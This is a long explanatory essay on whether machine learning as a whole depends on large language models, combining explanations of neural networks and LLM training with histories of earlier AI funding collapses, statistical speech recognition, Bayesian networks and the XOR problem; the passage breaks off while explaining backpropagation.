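# Does progress in machine learning depend on the fate of large language models?

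## What it would mean for machine learning to depend on language models

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer learns to do a task from examples instead of following rules written by hand. Spam filters, film recommendations, some weather forecasts and the chatbot ChatGPT all use it. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learned from vast amounts of text. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, LLMs have taken so much of the field's money and attention that people often mistake them for the whole field. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, writes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, that chatbots now "define modern AI in the minds of users and investors".

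People confidently disagree about whether the rest of machine learning would fail if LLMs did, partly because "depend" and "fail" can each mean several things. A weather model and a chatbot may share a network design, a chip supplier, an investor or nothing at all. The failure of LLMs could mean that they reach a technical limit or that the stock market crashes.

### How the technologies nest

Much of modern machine learning uses neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a connection strength, called a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. During training, a program shows the network an example, measures how wrong the output was, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions,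 the weights hold patterns that helped reduce the error, without anyone having programmed them in. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image network whose early layers learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and whose deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a neural network design whose central operation is called attention. The network cuts its input into pieces and represents each piece as a list of numbers. For each piece, it then computes how relevant the other pieces are and mixes in information from them in proportion to their relevance. In the sentence "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", attention allows the network to mix a lot of information from "trophy" into the numbers for "it".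 The pieces can be words, patches of a photograph or slices of a sound recording, and Bengio and colleagues credit the design with better translation, image recognition and speech recognition.

Almost every current LLM is a transformer, a type of neural network, that developers have trained to predict the next piece of text and then trained further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. But many transformers are not used for language, and many machine learning methods don't use neural networks at all. In *An AI Plateau?* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2025), Brian Basgen, a university technology manager, describes LLMs as a branch that has grown so fast that it "could easily be mistaken for the whole" tree.

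### Training a language model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect text from across the internet and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, its penalty is −log *p*. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty over an enormous number of predictions. The formula contains no rules of grammar or facts about chemistry, but a model can hardly predict well what follows "the boiling point of ethanol is" without learning some of both. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

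The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from people's preferences between two answers or, for mathematics and computer code, from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing when the model is used.

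Reinforcement learning predates LLMs. In the 2010s the British company DeepMind built systems that mastered Atari video games, using the game's score as the reward. Techniques have moved in both directions between LLMs and the rest of machine learning, which complicates any claim that one depends on the other.

### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system does one task or family of tasks, such as forecasting weather, while a general system handles many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that grew out of an international meeting in May 2026, gives self-driving cars as its example of a narrow system and excludes them from its scope.

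People draw the line between general-purpose and narrow AI in different places. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to related problems, such as finding where a small molecule will bind. Under the stricter definition above, it is narrow because all its tasks concern molecules. The choice matters because people often cite AlphaFold as an example of AI developed independently of chatbots, and a reader who sees it called "general-purpose AI" could easily assume it is related to ChatGPT.

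The distinction between narrow and general systems is also separate from the one between systems with and without language. For example, an LLM that a company has fine-tuned to do nothing but sort insurance claims is a narrow system.

### Four links

Suppose a hospital uses a program that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays. Its makers trained a transformer from scratch on labelled X-rays, so the program contains no weights from any LLM. They rent their chips from a cloud company whose largest customers train LLMs. To decide whether the program depends on language models, we need to check four possible links.

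| Link | Meaning | The scan reader |
|---|---|---|
| Direct dependence | The system contains a trained LLM, or its makers produced it by training one further | No |
| Method dependence | The system shares designs or training techniques with LLMs but none of their weights | Yes: it is a transformer |
| Resource dependence | The work relies on money, chips, software, staff or AI labour that exists because of LLMs | Partly: the rented chips |
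| Shared limit | A weakness would stop LLMs and other neural networks alike | Nobody knows in advance |

Method dependence is weaker than it sounds. If every LLM company closed tomorrow, attention would still work just as well on X-rays, because the design is public. The makers of X-ray models would lose the supply of improvements that LLM engineers develop for their own purposes and others borrow, but the effects would be slower to appear and harder to measure.

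LLM companies' spending supports the manufacture of chips that the scan reader also needs, but those companies also bid against its makers for the chips. If those companies left the market, renting chips might become cheaper at first, but better chips might arrive more slowly later. The makers may also use an LLM to write much of their code. This AI labour is also a form of resource dependence, even though no part of the LLM ends up in the product.

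This case involves no direct dependence on a language model, but the hospital could introduce it by buying a different product. Bengio and colleagues mention that a developer could take a general-purpose model and train it further on many radiological images. A hospital that bought such a product instead of the first one might notice no difference on the screen, but the product would inherit the strengths and faults of the underlying model, and its future versions would depend on that model's successors.

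The shared limit differs from the other three links because it involves no reliance. If neural networks in general performed poorly on inputs unlike their training data, the scan reader would make errors on images from a new make of X-ray machine, an LLM would make errors on an unfamiliar kind of problem, and both would stop improving at about the same time. Money spent on rescuing the LLM company would not improve the scan reader, though an observer could easily conclude that one system's stall had caused the other's.

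### Four things that could happen to language models

The capabilities of LLMs might stop improving. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a scenario for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI systems quickly do many tasks that take people hours but remain unreliable and need a good deal of human support. Possible causes include diminishing returns from larger training runs and trouble getting computing power. The OECD compares this with the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. LLMs would keep working after such a stall, just as aircraft kept flying. Whether the scan reader also stopped improving would depend on the cause. A shortage of fresh text would not affect a system that reads X-rays, but a general weakness of neural networks would.

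No such stall is visible in December 2026. Models have improved quickly on FrontierMath, for example, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experts gave even odds that models would solve 75% of its undergraduate-level problems by 2030. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026, up from a best score of about 5% in July 2025. This result counts against Basgen's suggestion in September 2025 that LLMs might be nearing a plateau, which rested partly on their trouble with complex reasoning.

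The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, publishes an expert panel's assessment every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports that the latest panel found the pace of the last five years unprecedented. The panel also concluded that scaling, the

method behind this progress, is meeting constraints on both the data and the computing power it needs in ever greater amounts. But the panel sees the frontier moving towards reasoning and towards computing at the time of use, so total gains can keep rising while those from scaling weaken, and a stall is hypothetical for now.

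Investors might withdraw even though the technology works. The AI100 panel, which calls the pace of AI unprecedented, also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM gives an older example: railways transformed the United States in the later nineteenth century, but overexcited investors paid for far too many of them. The data scientist Max Woolf, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that even the collapse of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would not end LLMs, because they are useful and some demand for them will always remain. A withdrawal would affect the scan reader through its makers' resources, since they might lose their own investors even as chips became cheaper.

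People often conflate these two possibilities. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a forum post, argues that weak profits and rising spending show that the models keep hitting technical bottlenecks. That inference is shaky, since a company can lose money on an excellent product if it spends far ahead of demand or if rivals undercut its prices. Still, one event could cause the other. The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and Bengio and colleagues point out that companies may sharply cut spending on it if revenue disappoints. Progress would then depend more on better algorithms.

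Governments or the companies themselves might halt training of the most capable models because they judged it too dangerous. The effect on other machine learning would depend on what they restricted. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a limit near that figure would not affect a hospital's X-ray model. Neither would a rule that exempted narrow systems by adopting the scope of the Singapore agenda. Restrictions on chip sales, however, could affect such models. A halt would not be evidence that LLMs and other machine learning share the same limits, because the LLMs would have stopped improving by human choice. Existing LLMs could also stay in service unless the rule covered their use.

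Lastly, LLMs might succeed so well that they replace narrow systems. Kyle Roth, who works on natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language), writes in *AI research is dead, long live AI* (2026) that his field has already been "completely hollowed out" and replaced by LLMs. This is one researcher's account of the field where LLMs would be most expected to take over, and the same need not happen to X-ray reading. But if a hospital already pays for a general model that reads X-rays well enough, it has little reason to buy a separate scan reader. The scan reader would then disappear because LLMs had succeeded, even though all four links in the table were unchanged.

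### Three answers

Some people expect the rest of AI to carry on even if LLMs falter. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, took this view in November 2025. *Hugging Face CEO warns the massive LLM bubble could burst next year* (Gülen, 2025) reports that he spoke of a bubble only in LLMs and named biology, chemistry, images, audio and video as other parts of AI.

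Others expect the failure of LLMs to hurt the rest of machine learning. If investors equate AI with chatbots, those who are disappointed may not distinguish between companies that use LLMs and companies that don't. An earlier column in Communications of the ACM recounts a precedent from the 1980s, when a boom in expert systems (programs built on rules taken from human specialists) collapsed into an "AI winter", a sharp fall in funding and interest.

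The third view is that the field would benefit, because LLMs are crowding out better ideas. In a June 2024 interview excerpted by the blog New Savanna (2024), the AI researcher François Chollet said that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also denies that LLMs lead to human-level intelligence. The second and third views could both be right, since the same crash could deprive a research group of resources for the first two years and leave the surviving groups more room for new ideas over the following ten.

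## What happened to the rest of AI when earlier approaches failed

All three answers are forecasts, and the nearest thing to a test of them is AI's past. Favoured approaches have disappointed their funders at least three times: machine translation in the United States after 1966, British research on thinking machines after 1973, and expert systems after 1987. In each case, it is fairly easy to establish what failed, but harder to find out who withdrew money and whether research that had not failed also lost funding.

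### Machine translation after 1966

For about a decade the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation funded research on programs to translate Russian technical papers into English. In 1964 they asked for an outside opinion from a new panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that none was "in immediate prospect".

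The programs had little beyond large dictionaries. *Automatic Translation of Natural Languages* (Kay, 1973) describes how the Air Force's machine looked up Russian stems and endings on a glass disk and chose among their possible grammatical classes by checking the item just before. ALPAC printed samples in which one system gave the reader both meanings of an ambiguous Russian word, "onion/bow", and another translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". In a reading test the committee cited, people who read raw machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing roughly halved both gaps, but it raised the Air Force's cost to $36 per thousand Russian words, while outside translators charged $33. The country also had more translators than work for them.

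The committee condemned only one application, machine translation. It thought that work on machine translation had done a great deal for linguistics, and it recommended that the government support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the committee that reviewed the report, wrote in a covering letter that some readers feared that people who read the report in isolation might stop supporting computational linguistics too. He also passed on Pierce's estimate that the subject deserved $2.5 million to $3 million a year.

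That fear proved justified. Kay, a computational linguist himself, wrote that for almost ten years any application for a project on language and computers, "however modest or sound", could expect a swift refusal, and that nobody acted on the committee's positive recommendations. Donald Walker, president of the field's professional association in 1968, recalls in *A Society in Transition* that the case for funding linguistics as a science "seemed to frighten rather than challenge the funding agencies". So a neighbouring field lost money over a failure that was not its own, against the explicit advice of the committee whose report set off the cuts.

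It is less certain how much of this ALPAC caused. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) credits the report with ending substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years and with making interest in the subject "almost shameful". But he also thinks people exaggerate its impact. Projects at the universities of Washington, Michigan and Harvard had ended before it appeared, while those at Wayne State and Texas lasted until 1972 and 1975. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the sponsoring agencies had already been cutting their spending for four or five years. ALPAC counted some $20 million of government spending, but Hutchins puts spending on American machine translation research nearer $12 million or $13 million, since much of the rest probably went on computer equipment.

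Despite the loss of research money, the Air Force kept its machine in daily use until 1970 and then installed a successor. Work also continued in Europe and Japan, where American agencies did not set the budgets.

Kay also saw a benefit. There were fewer projects, he wrote, but the discipline had "attained far greater maturity", because researchers no longer had to promise a working translator and could study the theoretical problems in its way. This gives some support to the view that a crash can help a field, but Kay was only one participant, and he concedes in the same article that translation quality had hardly improved.

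### British AI after 1973

The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, was receiving more and more requests for funding from AI researchers, especially from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. It asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, to survey the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from other scientists.

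Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or inferring the structure of a chemical. Category C was computer models of the brain and nervous system. Category B, for "bridge" and "building robots", covered machines that stacked blocks or solved puzzles, which researchers justified by what they might contribute to both automation and brain science. He judged that automation and brain modelling had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped, and that the robots had been a deep disappointment. Without B to connect them, he thought, the other two did not form a single field to fund, and automation belonged with engineering and brain modelling with biology and psychology.

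Lighthill's main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at every step, there are 100,000 possible plans of five steps and ten billion of ten, so a method that works on a toy problem soon becomes impractical on a realistic one. He observed that the programs that did work contained a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. He also used the earlier collapse of American machine translation research as evidence against British robotics. The "most notorious disappointments", he wrote, were in machine translation, and he cited the 1966 review of Russian-to-English translation as proof.

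Alan Bundy, who had arrived in Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, gives the usual account in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which is that Lighthill's report led to a drastic reduction in funding "not just in the UK, but across the World". A later introduction to the archived text of Lighthill and colleagues describes a massive loss of confidence in AI, lasting almost a decade, among British academics and their funding body.

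But the council may have been looking for a reason to cut. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council steered this apparently independent report from the start, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's apparent concern about costs. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing Michie's funding. If he is right, the loss of faith that people usually blame on the report was partly what led to it. Lighthill later denied having done any harm, claiming in a 1982 letter quoted by Agar that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" by moving Michie to the sidelines. He was not a neutral witness, but AI research in Edinburgh did continue after Michie lost influence.

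Lighthill's report was also more selective than its reputation suggests. He endorsed automation and brain modelling, so researchers who could present their work as either had an argument for keeping their grants. Researchers who could appeal only to the general promise of machine intelligence were most at risk of losing funding.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Popular histories often combine the Lighthill report with American cuts into a "first AI winter", which they date from 1974 to 1980. Haigh denies that it happened in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. He found that SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so AI was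 growing faster than the rest of computing. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English books through the decade, according to Google's word counts.

Many AI researchers remember an AI winter because, according to Haigh, a few laboratories did have one. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of that money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford, without competitive review or fixed deliverables. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding work that had no direct military use, and the agency began attaching more conditions to its money. The researchers affected were also the ones who gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Most people in AI worked at other universities, which had never had such contracts and so had less to lose.

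Membership figures, however, measure interest rather than funding. Anyone curious about AI could join SIGART, so its 2,000 new members are compatible with painful cuts at MIT. Membership of an American society is also weak evidence about Britain. Haigh's figures do rule out a general shrinking of the field, but Haigh says only that it "remains unclear" how, or whether, an attack on one British laboratory caused an international collapse in funding. The 1970s therefore favour the view that the rest of AI would carry on if large language models failed, since the field grew while its richest laboratories were under pressure.

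### Expert systems after 1987

Lighthill had observed that the programs that worked needed detailed knowledge of one subject, and the next boom grew out of that lesson. An expert system stores such knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". For example, a rule for assembling computers might be "if the order includes a disk drive, and no controller has been chosen for it, then add a controller". A separate program, the inference engine, finds a rule whose conditions match the facts of the case, adds its conclusion to those facts, and repeats the process. One rule's conclusion can satisfy another rule's condition, so the system reaches its answer through a chain of small steps.

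The engine itself contains no knowledge of computers or any other subject. Researchers at Stanford removed the rules for diagnosing blood infections from a system called Mycin, which left an empty shell, Emycin, that they could fill with rules from another profession. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts, wrote down candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules back to the faulty one and asked the expert what was wrong with it. People had to write and change every rule themselves, so the process did not resemble the training of a neural network.

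The showpiece was XCON, which a professor at Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers ordered computers in many different combinations of parts, and XCON turned each order into a list that the factory could build from. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, XCON's first release had 480 rules, and DEC estimated that XCON and a related program together saved it over $40 million a year.

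Results like this brought in investors and governments. Start-ups sold software tools for writing expert systems, and two MIT spin-offs sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, AI researchers' favourite programming language. Japan launched its Fifth Generation project, partly to build computers that people could address in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind Mycin, persuaded many Americans that the project was an economic threat. In 1983 DARPA, formerly ARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress military applications and choosing self-driving vehicles as a test case. The most ambitious project was Cyc. Its leader, Doug Lenat, wanted to write down enough everyday knowledge for a machine to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 years of human labour.

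At a conference in 1984, while the AI boom was still growing, Drew McDermott of Yale described how it might end. In his scenario, autonomous vehicles fail, the Japanese government loses interest, the start-ups go under, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". He called this scenario unlikely, but Haigh judges that most of it had come true by the end of the decade.

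The main commercial problem with expert systems was upkeep. Companies bought them to save on experts, but then had to hire new ones to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems. Few other firms could afford anything similar, especially since a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. Although XCON worked, the market for similar systems collapsed. Haigh compares this with relational databases, which also began as bold academic ideas and reached the market through start-ups at about the same time, but became standard for storing company records.

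AI lost several sources of money. Companies cut their purchases, and investors stopped backing start-ups. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle, and its leaders then moved computing research towards high-speed numerical calculation. Disappointment with AI was only part of the cause, because general budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed. The vehicle research that DARPA had funded at Carnegie Mellon still became a foundation for later work.

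This time the damage reached the whole field. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Grants became harder to get, which reduced the openings for doctoral students and young researchers. He found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. Haigh uses counts of people to argue that this winter was real, just as he used them to argue that the earlier one was not. The decline was not worldwide, as AI publications and funding in South Korea rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

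A researcher who gave up looks the same in attendance figures as one who took the same work to a conference with a different name, and a good deal of AI research did change its name.

### How the damage spread, and how work escaped it

Translation programs, block-stacking robots and medical rule systems had few parts in common. Hardly any of the work that suffered alongside them used the technology that had failed, so direct dependence explains little of the harm. But the projects were all called AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, Haigh describes AI as a brand, which unites unlike things and gives each of them the reputation of the whole. A program that proved theorems could attract money as a step towards a thinking machine, but it could also lose support when a sponsor lost faith in that goal. Haigh credits Agar with showing how this association made AI vulnerable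 to Lighthill.

A bad reputation does the most harm to a field when a few people control its funding. The three agencies that had paid for machine translation could close down most of that field in the United States, and one British council could decide the future of Edinburgh's laboratory. The damage was much smaller where the money came from other sources. Korean AI did not depend on DARPA, and a lecturer with a regular university post could keep teaching AI after grants ended. A strong funder could also protect a project. In 1971, when by Kay's account any proposal about language and computers would be refused, Terry Winograd completed SHRDLU at MIT, a program that answered typed English questions about toy blocks. ARPA's generous support for MIT may explain the exception.

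Some of the sponsors' suspicion was reasonable, however. Programs that proved theorems, played games or made plans all searched through possible combinations, so the combinatorial explosion affected all of them. A sponsor who saw one such program fail had some grounds to expect less of the next. But linguists who wanted computers to check their theories of grammar also lost their grants, though these failures gave sponsors no such grounds to doubt their work.

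Some AI work continued under other names. The idea of automating tasks with coded rules, which was behind expert systems, returned in the 1990s as "business logic", and similar rules became central to network security. "Expert system" had itself often been used as a less controversial term for AI. British AI researchers obtained their next large programme in the 1980s under the name "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". Neural network researchers mostly called their work pattern recognition, machine learning or something similar, partly because the AI establishment had excluded them and partly because the AI winter had given "AI" a bad reputation.

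Not every new name was meant to hide a connection to failed research. The Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics became the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in 1968, two years after the ALPAC report, but Walker recalls that members had already voted for the change in 1963, at a meeting that turned out not to have the authority. The association was also very small, with about 100 members in its first year or two by ACL's own account, so a few dozen people could decide such things. Pattern recognition had been a largely separate community since the 1950s and did not need to distance itself from AI.

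Renaming helped some people more than others. A programmer could sell a rule engine as business software, but a company with a warehouse of Lisp machines had a product that few people outside AI wanted. Because some research continued under other names, any count of work labelled "AI" makes the winter look harsher than it was.

### How far the comparison reaches

Three cases are very few, and they are not independent, since Lighthill used the first as evidence in the second. They are also famous because they went badly, so a list of them will overstate how often one failure spreads. When neural networks fell out of favour after 1969, for example, the rest of AI did well, and nobody calls that a winter. The best records also come from the United States and Britain, while the fragments from Japan, continental Europe and South Korea suggest that other countries often followed a different course.

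AI is funded differently now. Haigh's slides contrast the government-funded AI of the twentieth century, which few people applied outside the laboratory, with today's investor-funded AI, which large technology companies apply widely. No single committee or act of Congress could withdraw most of the present money, as a few officials could in 1966. But private investors may withdraw faster than a research council, which usually commits its grants for years at a time. The closest precedent is the commercial side of the 1980s boom, when start-ups lost their backers but universities kept their AI courses.

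The gap in use is even larger. Oak Ridge National Laboratory was one of the few satisfied customers for machine translation in 1967, and Nelson reported that 16 to 20 scientists there used the service regularly. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If LLMs stalled, those people would still have a product they find useful, whereas most of the AI that lost its funding in the 1970s and 1980s had hardly any users. But a useful product doesn't guarantee that its industry will survive, since DEC valued XCON highly and the industry around it still failed.

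Other kinds of machine learning are in more danger now than they were during the AI winter of the 1990s. Neural networks benefited then from not being called AI, but the term now refers mainly to them and to systems that generate text and images. The makers of the X-ray reader described earlier probably call it AI in their brochures. If LLMs gave AI a bad reputation, the makers would share that reputation without having used a language model, and they might go back to calling their product medical imaging software.

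## Where the replacements for failed approaches came from

Researchers were already developing the methods that replaced expert systems when the expert-systems industry failed in 1987. IBM had worked on statistical speech recognition since 1972, Judea Pearl had described his probability networks in 1982, and the technique used to train today's neural networks had appeared in *Nature* in 1986. The crash didn't produce these ideas, though it may have helped them spread. Somebody must have had a reason to fund them during the years when most AI researchers worked on other approaches.

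### Speech recognition at IBM

IBM took up speech recognition for a commercial reason. Frederick Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that the company feared computers would soon be powerful enough for all its customers, and that somebody suggested speech recognition because it would use a lot of computing power. Jelinek, who soon took charge of the speech group, was an information theorist, and only four of the group's first members knew anything about speech.

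He treated speech as a message sent over a noisy line. The speaker has words W in mind, and the machine receives only the sound A. It searches for the words that maximize P(A given W) × P(W), where P(A given W) is the probability that those words would produce that sound, and P(W) is the probability that anyone would say them.

For the first factor, IBM used hidden Markov models. Such a model moves through a series of states that an observer cannot see. At each step, it has a fixed probability of moving to each possible next state and of giving off each possible signal. For a spoken word, the hidden states are stages in its pronunciation, and the signals are slices of sound a hundredth of a second long, which IBM sorted into 200 types.

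The second factor depends on the transitions from one word to the next. At first the group used an artificial grammar, a hidden Markov model in which every transition produced a word. It generated sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol". In about 1978 the group moved on to real English and estimated the transition probabilities by counting, assuming that a word depends only on the two words before it. Suppose a collection of text contains "was the" 1,000 times, followed 20 times by "right" and never by "write". The estimate is 0.02 for "right" and 0 for "write", so the program chooses "right" even though the two words sound identical. But zero is too low, because people often say things that a given collection doesn't contain. The group therefore mixed in the frequencies of word pairs and single words, which gave "write" a very small probability.

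The group called its estimate of P(W) the "language model", a term Jelinek says it invented. An LLM also assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, but takes far more than two words into account.

Counting needed text that computers could read, and in the 1970s there was very little. In *Twenty Years of Bitext* (2013), Brown and Mercer, two members of the group, describe the search. IBM's manuals used too many different words for a system that could handle only 1,000, and so did the children's books that the group paid typists to copy. Laser patents worked because their subject was so narrow. The largest collection came from an antitrust case that the US government brought against IBM in 1969 and dropped 13 years later. Hundreds of operators had typed up the depositions for IBM, producing about 100 million words of text.

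By 1984 the system could transcribe sentences from a vocabulary of 5,000 words if the speaker paused between words. Jelinek says it ran in close to real time, but the historian Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. It is therefore unclear how practical the system was.

IBM did not regard any of this as AI, although ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, classified its own 1970s speech programme as AI. Most of ARPA's teams used templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek thought the best of their systems was Dragon, which two graduate students had based on hidden Markov models. Many language researchers rejected statistics on principle. In *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, Ney (2012) quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1969 called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion, and adds that most experts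 in language processing and AI agreed.

Around 1987 the group turned to machine translation, which had received little American research money since the ALPAC report. It used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, to estimate which words and sentences corresponded. An anonymous reviewer of its first paper wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science". Brown and Mercer recall that even at IBM, the head of computer science called translation a luxury, and that they feared for the project until DARPA (formerly ARPA) gave them a three-year contract. According to Haigh, statistical methods had moved into the mainstream of language research by about 1992.

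### Bayesian networks

Pearl, an engineering professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was much closer to the AI establishment. He was an expert on search methods and presented his new idea at the main American AI conference. Expert systems had to draw conclusions from uncertain evidence, and most of them used improvised rules to combine degrees of confidence. In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (Pearl, 1982), Pearl called it a "myth" that a practical program had to depart from the laws of probability.

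The belief was reasonable. A diagnosis that involves 30 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰ possible combinations, more than a billion, and in principle each needs its own probability. Pearl solved this by drawing a network with arrows from causes to effects and assuming that each fact depends directly only on its neighbours. For example, if a disease causes both fever and a rash, knowing about the fever doesn't help us predict the rash once we know whether the patient has the disease. If each fact after the first has only one direct cause, 30 facts require just 59 numbers: one for the first and two for each of the others.

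The network revises its estimates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose one patient in 100 has the disease, so the odds are 1 to 99, and a rash is 20 times as common among people with the disease as among people without it. For a patient with a rash, the odds become 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%.

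A program that reasons over a large network can count the same evidence twice. A rash makes the disease more likely and the disease makes a rash more likely, so a careless program could keep raising both probabilities until it was certain of both. Pearl prevented this by storing two numbers for each possible state of a fact, one for the support from its causes and one for the support from its effects. When the program uses one fact to update a neighbouring fact, it leaves out whatever that neighbour contributed, so a new piece of evidence spreads through the network once and stops.

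The National Science Foundation supported this work. Even so, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft recalls in a Communications of the ACM profile of Pearl that the mainstream still regarded people who shared Pearl's outlook as outsiders when the first conference on uncertainty in AI met in 1985. Suermondt, Cooper and Heckerman describe an early application in *A Combination of Cutset Conditioning with Clique-Tree Propagation in the Pathfinder System*, in which a medical computing group at Stanford used such networks to help with diagnosis. A new textbook published in 1995 paid special attention to probability and quickly became the standard one for AI courses.

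### What one layer cannot compute

Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, a neural network machine from the late 1950s, had a 400-pixel camera, a single layer of 512 adjustable weights, and eight outputs. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that having only one layer of adjustable weights severely limited what such a machine could compute.

The best-known example is "exclusive or" (XOR), where the output should be on if exactly one of two inputs is on, and off otherwise. Suppose the output turns on when the total *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ exceeds a threshold *t*, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the inputs (0 or 1) and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must stay off, so *t* cannot be negative. Either input alone must turn the output on, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each greater than *t*. With both inputs on, the total is *w*₁ +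 *w*₂, which is greater than 2*t* and therefore greater than *t*, since *t* is not negative. But the output must be off in this case, so the total cannot exceed *t*. No choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four conditions.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) gives an example. Both inputs feed the hidden unit with weight 1, and it turns on when its total exceeds 1.5. The output unit receives each input with weight 1 and the hidden unit with weight −2, and it turns on when its total exceeds 0.5.

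| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Off | 0 | Off |
| 1 and 0 | Off | 1 | On |
| 0 and 1 | Off | 1 | On |
| 1 and 1 | On | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | Off |

Minsky and Papert knew this, as Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge. But nobody had a dependable way for a network with hidden units to learn its weights. The training examples specify what the output should be, but not what a hidden unit should do.

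Money may also have influenced the dispute. In Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert retells the dispute as a fairy tale in which symbolic AI, based on rules and logic, wants to keep the funds of "Lord DARPA" for itself and sends him and Minsky to kill its sister, neural networks. The tale is ironic and hardly a confession, but it comes from one of the two men who wrote the book.

### How hidden units learn

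Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised, works out how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. After the network processes an example, the method calculates how a small change in each output unit's total input would change the error.

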